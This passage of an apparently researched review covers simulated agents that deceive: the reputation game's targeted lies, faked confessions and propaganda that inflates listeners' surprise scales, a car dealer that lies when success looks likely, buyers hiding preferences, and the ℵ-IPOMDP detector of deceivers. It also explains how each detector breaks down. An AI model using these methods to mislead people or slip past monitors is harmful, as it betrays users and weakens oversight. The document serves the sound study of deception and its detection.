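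A lie that fits the listener's beliefs very closely may do little to change them. In another run, Enßlin and colleagues gave the more accurate model to a liar that sometimes told the truth. Its lies repeated what the listeners had said earlier, with small changes, and so pulled their opinions back towards their earlier views. The reputation of the agent that was honest 80% of the time stayed too low in this run, but it had risen strongly when the liar had the standard model.

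Constant liars gain partly because they never confess. An ordinary liar is sometimes honest about itself, and then it sends its own counts, which show that it usually lies. If the counts make it look worse than the listener already thought, most listeners are certain that the message is honest, because a lie would have made it look better. In one run, where the listeners didn't check whether messages fitted their own opinions, a liar's early boasts gave it a high reputation. It then confessed twice to one listener, who told the other, and its reputation never recovered.

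Several single runs with otherwise ordinary liars fit this explanation. One liar that preferred to talk about its listeners gave away less about itself, and its reputation rose slightly. Another talked mostly about itself and confessed more often, so the others settled on their opinion of it sooner. A third never blushed when it lied, but this helped only a little because it still confessed. However, a constant liar also promotes itself more often, and the 100 runs don't separate the effect of this from the effect of never confessing.

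All three versions estimate what the listener believes and build their lies from that estimate. The comparison is therefore between a fairly good model of the listener and a somewhat better one, and it doesn't show that liars can do without a model. The errors in the table above suggest that once the estimate is close, further accuracy may help little, even if a bad estimate would ruin the lie.

No run tests this directly. In the closest one, three agents ignore what messages say, so they never learn one another's opinions, and their lies about each other stay at the starting estimate of 0.5. Because the agents ignore these messages too, the run cannot show whether such lies would persuade a listener. A better test would keep ordinary listeners and prevent only the liar from updating its estimates.

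Enßlin and colleagues also describe the ordinary liar inconsistently. They say it is honest 27% of the time when they introduce the simulations, but 14% of the time when they report the 100 runs, and they don't explain the difference. The liar's average estimate of its own honesty in those runs was 0.16, which fits 14% better because agents know when they are lying. This isn't conclusive, though, because agents are also influenced by what others say about them. The ordinary liar's reputation of 0.2 is slightly better than it deserves if the correct figure is 14%, and worse if it is 27%. The constant liars' reputation of 0.4 is undeserved because they are never honest.

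The game is also chaotic, so a small change early in a run can lead to a very different outcome. Enßlin and colleagues describe their numerical results as possible scenarios, not as proof.

### Deciding whether to lie at all

Agents in the reputation game choose how big a lie to tell, but chance determines whether they lie. The deceiver designed by Sarkadi and colleagues has a fixed set of answers, and decides whether to lie by judging whether the lie is likely enough to work.

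In their example, a car dealer knows that a car is unsafe but wants a customer to buy it. The customer asks whether it is safe. The dealer believes that the customer will buy a car if he thinks it is safe, so the dealer works through each possible answer:

- "It isn't safe." The customer will believe this and won't buy the car.
- "It's safe." The customer will believe this and decide to buy the car.

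Only the second answer gets the dealer what he wants. Before using it, he estimates its chance of success by multiplying the customer's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence in his model of the customer. If each is 0.8, the estimate is 0.51. This is enough for the reckless type of deceiver described earlier, but the cautious type would tell the truth. The customer is sceptical, meaning he believes an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75 and otherwise believes the opposite. His trust is 0.8, so the reckless dealer's lie works.

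When the customer's trust is only 0.4, the estimated chance of success is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26. A reckless dealer still lies, but the customer believes the opposite and doesn't buy the car. A cautious dealer admits that the car is unsafe, but the customer again believes the opposite and buys it.

Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", although their definition of deception requires an intention. They conclude that scepticism can make a listener easier to deceive, but this is true of their sceptical customer mainly because he treats a doubtful answer as proof of the opposite. If he had merely ignored the answer, he would not have concluded that the car was safe.

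The cautious dealer doesn't foresee the sale because he works through the answers assuming that the customer will believe whatever he says. He considers the customer's trust only afterwards, when deciding whether the lie is worth the risk. If he had taken that trust into account when predicting the customer's reaction to each answer, he would have seen that the truth would sell the car. Sarkadi and colleagues note that a deceiver would need a higher level of theory of mind to plan such a sale.

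They also chose the values for trust, skill and confidence themselves, so their results show what can happen under these rules, but not how often a deceiver that plans this way would succeed.

Unlike the reputation game, their design includes a measure of how sure the speaker is about its model of the listener. A liar in the reputation game uses the same safety factor of 0.3 whether it has heard the listener's opinion many times or never. If it tracked how reliable each estimate was, it could tell smaller lies to the listeners it knew least about.

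## How does a listener detect a targeted lie, and how does detection break down?

A liar in the reputation game tells listeners something close to what they already think. Listeners cannot look up the truth, so they must look for cues that are more common in lies than in honest messages. Enßlin and colleagues gave their agents five strategies for doing this. Each cue has its own likelihood ratio, and a listener multiplies the ratios of the cues it uses to get R in the credibility rule, y = 1/(1 + R(1/x − 1)). Multiplying is correct only if the cues are independent, an assumption that Enßlin and colleagues admit is not entirely realistic.

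| Listener | Cues it uses | R when the speaker doesn't blush |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | None | 0 |
| Deaf | Reputation and blushing, but not what the message says | 0.9 |
| Uncritical | Reputation and blushing, and it learns from what the message says | 0.9 |
| Critical | Also confessions and surprise | 0.9 × S²/2, or 0 for a confession |
| Smart | Also the speaker's apparent beliefs and aims | 0.9 × S²/2 × e^(B − W), or 0 for a confession |

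S, B and W are all surprises divided by the listener's surprise scale. S uses the message's surprise, B measures how far the message is from what the speaker seems to believe, and W measures how far it is from what the speaker seems to want the listener to believe.

### Listeners that don't check the claim

A naive listener gives every message a credibility of 1, so it believes any lie. Naive listeners do badly even when nobody is deceiving them, because they accept one another's first impressions and agree too soon.

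A deaf listener ignores what messages say and learns about a speaker only from whether the speaker blushes. In a 300-round game with three agents, each agent speaks to each of the others about 300 times. A given listener will see an agent blush about 22 times if it lies 73% of the time, about six times if it lies 20% of the time, and about once if it lies 3% of the time. In Enßlin and colleagues' run, deaf listeners learned slowly but got the others' honesty roughly right.

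A liar facing a deaf listener benefits from never blushing, but not from exaggerating. Each message without a blush counts as slight evidence of honesty, so the reputation of a liar that never blushes would keep rising.

An uncritical listener also takes in what messages say, so it can learn from other agents' experience. In the run with uncritical listeners, the agents' estimates of one another's honesty became much more accurate than those of the deaf listeners. (Enßlin and colleagues disagree with themselves about whether uncritical listeners recognise confessions. Their summary table includes this cue, but their formula leaves it out.)

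Huge lies defeat an uncritical listener because it gives a wild boast the same credibility as a modest one, but shifts its opinion further in response. In one run, a liar's confessions ruined its reputation, and Enßlin and colleagues think the liar would probably have recovered if it had told much bigger lies.

A boast can do damage even if the listener almost entirely disbelieves it. In one example, the listener has counted one honest statement and 23 lies from a speaker, so the speaker's reputation is 0.08. The speaker then claims the reverse, 23 honest statements and one lie. The listener gives this claim a credibility of 0.08 and revises the counts to zero honest statements and 6.8 lies. The speaker's reputation rises only to 0.11, but the listener's record shrinks from 24 statements to about seven, so the next boast will move it more easily.

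The record shrinks because the listener should now think the speaker is very probably a liar but has a small chance of being very honest, and no single pair of counts can express that. The closest pair represents the old opinion, held with less certainty.

### Judging a message by its surprise

A critical listener protects itself from wild boasts by distrusting messages that differ greatly from its own opinion. It assumes that the surprise, S, of honest messages follows the probability curve e^(−S), which peaks at S = 0, and that the surprise of lies follows (S²/2)e^(−S), which peaks at S = 2. Dividing the second curve by the first gives R = S²/2. Enßlin and colleagues call these curves an ad hoc assumption.

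The table shows how much credibility a critical listener gives a message when the speaker doesn't blush.

| S | R | Credibility at reputation 0.2 | Credibility at reputation 0.5 | Credibility at reputation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

This works well against liars who ignore what the listener thinks. In an early version of the game, liars distorted their own opinions instead of the listener's. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* (2022), a follow-up by the game's designers, reports that this approach "failed grandiosely" because such lies were more surprising than honest messages.

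Critical listening also makes agents slower to accept honest messages. In one run, an honest agent took 291 messages to come to share another agent's low opinion of the liar, compared with 150 when listeners were uncritical and the sequence of conversations was the same.

A targeted lie fools the critical listener. Liars in the game aim for S = 0.3 on average, which gives the lie a credibility of 0.96 if the speaker's reputation is 0.5, and still 0.73 if it is 0.1. If a liar repeats the listener's opinion exactly, S is zero and the listener is certain that the liar is being honest, however often the liar has lied before.

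The listener is using the wrong likelihood ratio. Suppose honest messages follow the curve that critical listeners assume, and liars estimate the listener's opinion and surprise scale correctly. Lies then have an average surprise S of 0.3, and the true ratio of lie to honest likelihood for surprise is 3.3e^(−2.3S). This is greater than 1 when S is below about 0.5, so a close fit with the listener's opinion is evidence that a message is a lie. At S = 0.3, a listener using the true ratio would give a speaker of reputation 0.5 a credibility of 0.40. But this listener would also trust very surprising messages, so liars could go back to telling huge lies.

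Confessions are easy to fake as well. *Behavioral Influence of Social Self Perception in a Sociophysical Simulation* (2023) adds a more sophisticated liar to the game, which sometimes gains by describing itself as slightly worse than the listener thinks. Suppose Trofim's counts for Pavel are (6, 2), a reputation of 0.70, and he thinks Pavel sees himself the same way. Pavel falsely gives his own counts as (6, 2.1). Trofim takes this for a confession, so he adds the extra 0.1 of a lie but also credits Pavel with one honest statement for confessing. Pavel's reputation rises to 0.72. This works as long as Pavel admits to less than about 0.4 of an extra lie.

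### Comparing a message with what the speaker believes and wants

The smart listener uses its knowledge of how liars build messages to check whether a message is closer to what the speaker seems to believe or to what the speaker seems to want the listener to believe. It multiplies the critical listener's R by e^(B − W), which is large when the message is far from the speaker's apparent belief and close to their apparent aim.

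Suppose Trofim's opinion of Lev is (6, 2), his surprise scale is 1 and he gives Pavel a reputation of 0.5. From earlier conversations, he estimates that Pavel privately thinks Lev is a liar, with counts of (2, 6), but wants Trofim to believe (8, 2). Pavel now says (11, 2), which is an average-sized lie for the game. The surprise to Trofim is only 0.31 nits, so a critical listener would give the message a credibility of 0.96. But the message is 6.4 nits from what Pavel seems to believe and 0.1 nits from what he seems to want Trofim to believe. The difference of 6.3 nits gives an extra factor of e^6.3, or about 540, so a smart listener would give the message a credibility of 0.04.

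Pavel can deceive a smart listener too if he tells a smaller lie. The message (8, 2) matches his apparent aim exactly and is 4.9 nits from his apparent belief, so the extra factor is about 140. But the message surprises Trofim by only 0.07 nits, so S²/2 is small enough to keep R at about 0.3. Trofim gives the lie a credibility of 0.76 even though he has worked out what Pavel believes and wants. A smart listener still uses the critical listener's surprise ratio, so it still too readily trusts a message that agrees with what it already believes.

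A smart listener also needs good estimates, and it builds both from the speaker's earlier messages. If the speaker keeps repeating the same lie and the listener gives it some credibility each time, both estimates move towards the lie. B and W then become nearly equal, and the comparison no longer helps the listener detect the lie. A speaker who never reveals an honest opinion can exploit this. Enßlin and colleagues note that liars could find ways to evade or even exploit smart detection, but did not study any.

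The paper describes smart listeners as only slightly better at telling lies from honest messages. When an agent that always lied used the smart strategy, the reputations of the two more honest agents rose in the 100 runs. The paper attributes this to the liar mistaking the other two for liars less often.

### When large surprises become normal

Critical and smart listeners both measure surprise against a scale they learn from experience. After each message, the listener updates the scale by taking the median of the last ten surprises that were greater than zero and dividing it by √π (about 1.77). The divisor is √π because the median would be roughly that many units of the scale if half of all messages were lies.

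Suppose a speaker with a reputation of 0.5 makes a claim that surprises the listener by 3 nits. If the listener's scale is 1, S is 3 and the claim's credibility is 0.20. If the scale has grown to 10 because the listener is used to more disagreement, S is only 0.3 and the credibility is 0.96, even though the claim, the speaker's reputation and the listener's own opinion are the same.

A larger scale also weakens the smart listener's extra cue, because B and W are measured on the same scale. If Trofim's scale were 10 instead of 1, the factor against Pavel's lie of (11, 2) would fall from 540 to about 1.9, and the lie's credibility would rise from 0.04 to more than 0.99.

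*Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* argues that a fixed scale, though simpler, wouldn't work because groups differ in how large their lies are and how much honest members disagree. In a group where honest opinions typically differ by 3 nits, a listener with a fixed scale of 1 would give most honest strangers a credibility of about 0.20. The listener would be hard to deceive with a big lie, but would also learn very little from anyone.

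A listener gives suspected lies less weight when it estimates what a speaker believes, but it counts every surprise equally when it updates its surprise scale. This weakens detection because even a lie that the listener rejects outright makes the next one seem more normal.

A listener of this kind therefore cannot keep firmly rejecting a claim that it hears repeatedly. After ten equally surprising messages, the median surprise equals that of each message, so S is 1.77 and R is about 1.4, whether each message carries 5 nits of surprise or 500. A speaker with a reputation of 0.5 would then get a credibility of 0.41 for a claim that the listener might have dismissed completely the first time.

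To do this, the liar has to cause at least half of the listener's last ten surprises, because a few outrageous lies barely move the median.

### Three listeners under propaganda

Enßlin and colleagues tested this weakness by having a liar repeat the same extreme boast for 75 rounds without ever blushing. The liar claimed to have made 1,000 honest statements and told no lies, which amounts to an honesty of 0.999. Three listeners heard the boast every round and couldn't talk to one another. They differed only in their initial trust in the liar.

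The table shows how a critical listener should respond to the first boast according to the game's formulas.

| Listener | Initial counts for the liar | Initial trust | Surprise of the first boast (nits) | Credibility of the first boast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | (0, 3) | 0.2 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Neutral | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.06 |
| Trusting | (3, 0) | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.30 |

When all three listeners were uncritical, they quickly came to think highly of the liar. Its reputation kept rising but never reached 0.999, because listeners add only the part of a message that seems new to them, whereas a naive listener would have accepted the whole claim at once.

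When the listeners were critical, the sceptical and neutral ones initially trusted the liar even less than before. But after five rounds, when boasts made up half of their last ten surprises, its reputation with both began to rise. All three listeners eventually raised their opinion of the liar, and those who had trusted it least at the start raised it most.

The sceptic's distrust made it vulnerable. Each boast it rejected lowered its opinion of the liar, which made the next boast more surprising. The first boast carried 27 nits of surprise, and the second, after one rejection, carried about 34. By the game's formulas, the fifth boast would raise the sceptic's surprise scale from 1 to about 8, and the sixth would raise it to about 17. The neutral listener's scale would reach only about 2 after the fifth boast.

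The scale also falls more slowly than the surprises do. Suppose the sceptic's opinion of the liar has risen to 0.5, with counts of (0, 0), but its scale is still 17. Another boast would surprise it by 5.9 nits, about a third of its scale, so it would give the boast a credibility of 0.95. A listener with the same opinion but a scale of 2 would give it about 0.2. The sceptic can therefore come to trust the liar more than listeners who were more trusting at the start.

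The effect on the critical listeners did not last. Once they had heard the claim many times, it contained nothing new that could raise the liar's reputation. They still thought each boast was probably a lie, so the liar's reputation fell again. Enßlin and colleagues say the liar would have to keep increasing its claim to prevent this. Their later discussion of the experiment says the listeners "converted eventually" to the liar's view, which leaves out this decline.

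These results come from only one run for each type of listener, with one listener at each level of trust and no random events. They show that propaganda can move a sceptic further than a believer under these rules, but not how often this would happen with other starting opinions, a longer memory or a different claim.

### What happened when the listeners could talk

Enßlin and colleagues then let the three critical listeners talk to each other. After each boast, every listener honestly told the other two what it now thought of the liar. Each listener therefore heard two honest messages for every boast, which in principle could keep its surprise scale low.

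This helped the neutral and trusting listeners, who came to trust each other and distrust the liar. But the sceptic fell out with both of them, despite their high initial opinion of it, and then accepted the propaganda even more than it had alone. Enßlin and colleagues explain that the other listeners' opinions of the liar were so different from the sceptic's that they raised its surprise scale further. Honest messages protect a listener's scale only if they are close to what it already thinks, and honest advice that it doesn't believe helps it little.

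In the last run, Enßlin and colleagues made the sceptic smart and left the other two critical. The sceptic's opinion of the liar went up and down, but it eventually recognised the boasts as propaganda and persuaded the others to distrust the liar too.

The smart listener was nearly fooled. When its opinion of the liar was highest, its counts were (−0.39, −0.92), which gives the liar a reputation of 0.88. The game allows counts down to −1, and these negative counts mean the listener thought the liar was probably either very honest or very dishonest. The listener had stored almost no evidence for this opinion, so new messages could still reverse it.

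The run doesn't show how much of the improvement came from smart detection alone. Enßlin and colleagues never exposed a smart listener to the propaganda in isolation, and the only listener they made smart was the one that started out most sceptical. A fuller test would make each of the three listeners smart in turn, with and without conversation.

### How liars can retrain a detector without trying to

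Surprise scales can grow in ordinary play as well as in the propaganda runs, which repeatedly force one message on the listeners. In games without a special liar, the scales usually stay within a factor of ten of their starting value. But in one run with a liar that never told the truth, preferred to talk about itself and sought out the most reputable listener, the liar's own scale grew to about 100 times the usual level.

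The liar had not planned this. It had won a high reputation, but it had a low opinion of itself because it knew how often it lied. Whenever other agents told it how honest they thought it was, it was surprised, and its scale grew.

Agents also size their lies by this scale, so one with a scale of 100 aims for an average surprise of 30 nits. Such lies may not convince anyone at first, but they raise the listeners' scales. The listeners then tell bigger lies, which raises everyone's scale further. *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* describes this as a runaway process in which agents' expressed opinions become extreme. Enßlin and colleagues compare it to gaslighting, in which someone deliberately confuses a victim about what to believe, though the liar isn't programmed to do this.

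Even without lies, a listener whose honest opinions differ from those of everyone around it will develop a large surprise scale, which will make later lies harder for it to notice.

*Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective* argues that any agent that learns from others and wants to resist exaggerated claims will need something like a surprise scale. If so, the weakness could arise well beyond this game, since anyone who sends enough messages can retrain a detector that learns what is normal from the messages it receives. How easily this happens depends on the learning rule. The game's rule is unusually easy to exploit because it stores only ten surprises and counts rejected lies in full.

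One remedy would be to weight each surprise by the message's credibility, as listeners already do when they estimate what a speaker believes. The sceptic gave the first boast a credibility of only 0.001, so the sceptic's scale would barely have moved. However, a listener who joined a group with wide but honest disagreements would distrust most of what it heard and take much longer to learn that such disagreement was normal. A patient liar could also still get past this defence by starting with lies small enough to be believed and gradually making them larger as the listener's scale grew.

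## What does each side gain by reasoning one level deeper?

Liars in the reputation game don't work out how a listener will judge a message. A speaker that did would be reasoning one level deeper, and a listener could go deeper still by allowing for such speakers. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates this contest with a buyer that wants to hide its preferences from a seller.

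### A buyer that hides what it wants

The buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it while the seller watches. The seller then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer buys one of them. The seller knows how far away each fruit was, but not how much the buyer values it. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The payoffs are

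buyer's payoff = (value of first fruit − distance walked) + (value of second fruit − price paid)

seller's payoff = price paid.

The buyer makes no statements but can deceive the seller through its first choice. Each agent assumes the other reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does.

- The level-0 buyer takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the walk, and ignores the seller.
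- The level-1 seller works backwards from that choice. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the apple is probably worth at least 8 to it, so the seller charges just under 8.
- The level-2 buyer simulates the prices that would follow each choice, and picks the fruit with the best total payoff.
- The level-3 seller interprets the choice as a level-2 buyer's.
- The level-4 buyer plans around the level-3 seller's prices.

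(The paper numbers the levels from −1, so its "ToM(1)" buyer is at level 2 here.)

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away. The buyer values an apple at 0.5 and an orange at 9.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume buyers always take the better option, though in the paper they sometimes take the worse one.

A level-0 buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The level-1 seller concludes that an orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total payoff of 1.

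A level-2 buyer eats the apple, which costs it 0.5. The seller now thinks the buyer values apples at 1 or more, and its most profitable prices are 5.25 for an apple and 4.75 for an orange. The buyer gets its orange for 4.75 and ends up with 4.25 in total. The seller receives 4.75 instead of 9.

A level-3 seller knows that every level-2 buyer would take the apple when the orange is this far away, so it learns nothing from the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. A level-4 buyer can't improve on this, because walking to the orange would show that it wanted oranges very much. It takes the apple, as a level-2 buyer would.

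The table gives the average results for these distances if all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely.

| Buyer | Seller | Information in the buyer's choice (bits) | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level 1 | 0.47 | 6.18 | 5.41 |
| Level 2 | Level 1 | 0 | 6.51 | 4.99 |
| Level 2 | Level 3 | 0 | 6.50 | 5.00 |
| Level 4 | Level 3 | 0 | 6.50 | 5.00 |

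Nearly all the change comes from the buyer's move to level 2. Level-3 reasoning stops the seller from being misled, but the seller regains only about 0.01 because it cannot recover information the buyer no longer reveals.

### How the information disappears

The information in the third column is what Alon and colleagues call the mutual information between the buyer's values, r, and its first choice, a:

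I(r; a) = H(a) − H(a | r).

H(a) measures how uncertain the choice is to someone who doesn't know the buyer's values, and H(a | r) measures how uncertain it remains to someone who does. In the example, one level-0 buyer in ten walks to the orange, so the choice gives an average of 0.47 bits of information about the buyer's values. Level-2 buyers all take the apple, so their choice gives no information about their values.

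Alon and colleagues' second measure is how far the choice moves the seller's beliefs, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures surprise in the reputation game. When a buyer takes the apple in the example, a level-1 seller's beliefs move by 0.15 bits, even if the buyer is at level 2 and its choice carries no information. A level-3 seller's beliefs don't move.

In the paper's simulations, too, level-2 buyers hide their preferences most when one fruit is close, but they can still hide them somewhat when the distances are less extreme. If the apple is 7 steps away, a level-0 buyer takes it when it is worth more than 7, but a level-2 buyer takes it only when it is worth more than about 7.5. A level-1 seller therefore underestimates how much some buyers like apples. A level-3 seller knows about the higher threshold and treats a long walk to a fruit as especially strong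 evidence that the buyer likes it.

Level-4 buyers manage only small deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in settings like this one.

These agents only maximise their payoffs, and none is instructed to hide information or be suspicious. The deception comes from combining that aim with a model of the other side. If the seller couldn't use what it learned against the buyer, the buyer would have no reason to hide anything.

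### Why a shallower agent can't model a deeper one

A level-2 buyer can simulate everything a level-1 seller does, including how it turns a choice into a price. The seller can't do the same to the buyer, because a complete model of the buyer would include the buyer's model of the seller, which would have to include the seller's new model of the buyer, and so on without end.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) say that this limit applies to every framework in which agents model one another recursively. They illustrate it with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

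The level-1 receiver considers three possible senders, all at level 0. Two are self-interested and start with offers close to zero, but raise them if the receiver refuses. One wants to keep at least 0.1 per round and the other at least 0.5. The third sender makes random offers. Refusing a low offer can get a better one from a self-interested sender, but it is pointless against a random sender, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender offers.

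A level-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a self-interested level-0 sender would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver believes the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. The low offers don't reveal the deception, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the minimum it wants to keep.

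The receiver applies Bayes' theorem correctly, but only to the explanations it has considered. "Random" can be the most probable of these even when it poorly explains what the sender is doing.

The asymmetry limits an agent's ability to simulate an opponent's reasoning, but simulation is only one way to predict what the opponent will do. The judge in the persuasion model knows the prosecutor's policy without simulating anything. A seller that met many buyers could learn from its sales records that people who eat the nearest apple often buy oranges, without understanding why. Alon and colleagues exclude this kind of learning from the fruit game by having the buyer and seller meet only once.

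The receiver could also try to reason more deeply. *ℵ-IPOMDP* warns that this could become an arms race that takes a lot of computation. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* studies this kind of arms race in an evolving society of agents.

### Noticing a trick without understanding it

*ℵ-IPOMDP* proposes a cheaper defence, in which the shallower agent checks whether any opponent it can model would behave like the one it faces. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to plan when other agents' beliefs are uncertain. The Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph) marks the opponents that the agent can't model. After each round, the agent takes these steps:

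1. For each type of opponent it can model, it simulates 200 ways the game could have gone so far.
2. It checks whether the opponent's moves are typical of that type. In the ultimatum game, it compresses the real sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. A long run of identical offers compresses unusually well, so it doesn't look random.
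3. It checks whether its own total reward is typical of a game against that type.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If at least one type remains, it continues with its usual strategy. If none remains, it switches to a fallback strategy that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the opponent.

Two numbers, δ for the moves and ω for the reward, set how strict the checks are. If ω is 0.1, the total reward must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. If ω is 0.3, it must fall between the 30th and 70th. (Alon and colleagues sometimes describe a small ω as tight, but their algorithm makes it the more lenient setting.)

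In the ultimatum game, the receiver's fallback is to refuse every later offer. This hurts both players, but a level-2 sender can simulate the receiver and predict the refusal, which gives the sender a reason to behave better before it happens.

The reward check also limits how much even a very clever deceiver can take. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, and their total falls between 4.6 and 7.4 about 80% of the time. If ω is 0.1, a sender posing as random must therefore hand over about 4.6 units to pass the check in the last round.

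In the reputation game, a liar can repeat an outrageous claim to make a listener tolerate large surprises. That wouldn't work here, because the agent bases its standard of normal behaviour on its own simulations. But the deceiver can still learn exactly where the limits are and stay just inside them.

### What the defence costs

Level-2 senders responded to the checks by varying their offers and making some higher ones. They still pretended to be random and eventually set off the alarm. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

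A smaller gap doesn't necessarily make the receiver better off, since refusing every offer hurts the receiver too. The table shows the receiver's approximate earnings per round when both checks are lenient.

| Sender | Without the checks | With lenient checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceiver that wants to keep at least 0.5 | 0.1 | Slightly more than 0.1 |
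| Genuinely random | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the checks, the receiver earns about 0.1 more per round against the less demanding deceiver, but about 0.1 less against a random sender, which isn't trying to deceive it. On these figures, the checks raise its average earnings only if such deceivers outnumber random senders. Against the more demanding deceiver, the receiver earns less with stricter checks than it would by being deceived, although the checks also cut the deceiver's earnings substantially.

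The checks often produce false alarms. When ω is 0.1, a fifth of outcomes lie outside the range the reward check accepts, so it rules out about a fifth of genuinely random senders in the first round. The agent then tests the sender again after every round and never restores a type it has ruled out. In the simulations, the chance of a false alarm was below 50% at the most lenient settings and close to 100% at the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive and suggest replacing its yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits.

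Alon and colleagues also tested the defence in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. One player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. The fallback is minimax, the strategy with the best worst-case result. They report broadly similar findings.

The two games test the defence only for a level-1 agent facing a level-2 deceiver. Alon and colleagues expect it to work against deeper deceivers but haven't tested this.

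### How quickly the gains shrink

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured the value of deeper reasoning by having simulated agents play each other repeatedly in four zero-sum games. One was rock–paper–scissors. Two were five-move versions of it, one where each move loses to one other move and one where each loses to two. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one in each of five rounds, and the higher token wins the round.

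In rock–paper–scissors, the agents reason as follows.

- Level 0: "She has mostly played paper, so I'll play scissors."
- Level 1: "I have mostly played paper, so she'll play scissors. I'll play rock."
- Level 2: "She has mostly played paper, so she'll expect me to play scissors and will play rock. I'll play paper."

In all four games, agents at levels 1 and 2 clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply. Level 3 added only a small advantage. The pattern was the same in the games with five moves, which suggests that the small gain at level 3 was not just a result of rock–paper–scissors having so few moves.

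Depth helps in these games only if the opponent is predictable. An agent that picks its moves at random breaks even on average against opponents at any level, but it can't exploit any of them. De Weerd and colleagues note that random play earned only an average score in rock–paper–scissors programming competitions. The winning program in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for opponents doing the same to it.

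These results concern prediction more than deception. The players move at the same time and send no messages, so the games don't measure how much an agent that reasons more deeply could gain by planting a false belief. The fruit game does allow this, and there too the gains were small beyond the buyer's first deception and the seller's response to it.

### When deeper reasoning backfires

The computation needed grows quickly as agents reason more deeply. Alon and colleagues estimate that an agent at level k in the numbering used here has to solve |M|^(k−1) planning problems, where |M| is the number of possible models of the other agent. With ten models, a level-2 buyer has to solve 10 problems and a level-4 buyer 1,000, but the buyer gained nothing from the extra computation in the worked example.

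An agent can also do worse by reasoning more deeply if it misjudges its opponent's level. Suppose the apple is 7 steps away and a level-0 buyer that values it at 7.2 takes it. A level-1 seller would charge just under 7 for the next apple, and the buyer would pay. A level-3 seller wrongly assumes that the buyer delayed its choice to mislead it, as a level-2 buyer would, so it charges 7.5. The buyer buys an orange for 2.5 instead, and the seller earns about 4.5 less than a level-1 seller would have.

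Most level-0 buyers that walk 7 steps for an apple value it at more than 7.5 and would pay the higher price. But if all values are equally likely, one in six would switch to the orange. The level-3 seller would then earn 6.67 on average from buyers that took the apple, compared with about 7 for the level-1 seller.

Reasoning too deeply can also destroy trust. In *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that agents with too sophisticated a theory of mind became paranoid and lost both trust and reward. According to Alon's summary of the study (2023), this happened when very deep reasoners played the ultimatum game against very simple players that chose at random. A receiver that knows clever senders pretend to be random may mistake a truly random sender for a clever one. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* likewise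 finds that overly cautious agents suspect honest partners of trickery and do worse as a result.

De Weerd and colleagues' agents are less prone to this mistake because they don't assume they know their opponent's level. A level-2 agent makes separate predictions using levels 0, 1 and 2, and tracks how far it can trust each one. If its opponent always plays rock, it can stop looking for a hidden plan and play paper.

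*ℵ-IPOMDP* suggests a similar change to its own agents, which would consider opponents at every level below their own. This should reduce false alarms, but it would also make deception easier to hide. The alarm sounds only when no type fits, so each type the agent adds to its list gives a deceiver another one to imitate. The level-2 sender in the ultimatum game could pass as random only because the receiver thought it might meet a random sender.

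## Do people lie and detect lies in this way?

Simulated agents predict what other agents will think because programmers built them to. People may not do this, since it takes effort. A liar could instead follow a simple habit, such as keeping lies close to the truth. If listeners are bad at spotting lies, a liar also has little reason to predict what they will think.

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, point out that most experiments on lying could not show whether people lie and detect lies in this way. Liars in these experiments usually faced no risk of being caught, and studies of detection concentrated on faces and voices. They designed a game in which a liar can be caught and a false accusation is penalized.

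### The marble game

Both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The speaker draws ten at random, out of the listener's sight, and reports how many are red. The listener then accepts the report or calls it a lie. In one version, the speaker earns a point for each red marble reported and the listener earns one for each blue marble. The table shows the points when the speaker reports seven red.

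| | Speaker drew seven red | Speaker lied |
|---|---|---|
| Listener accepts | Speaker 7, listener 3 | Speaker 7, listener 3 |
| Listener challenges | Speaker 7, listener −2 | Speaker −5, listener 5 |

The aim is to win by as many points as possible, so a listener should challenge a report of r red marbles when its credibility is below 2r/(2r + 5). This threshold is 0.55 for a report of three and 0.74 for a report of seven, so a claim that favours the speaker more has to be more believable to go unchallenged.

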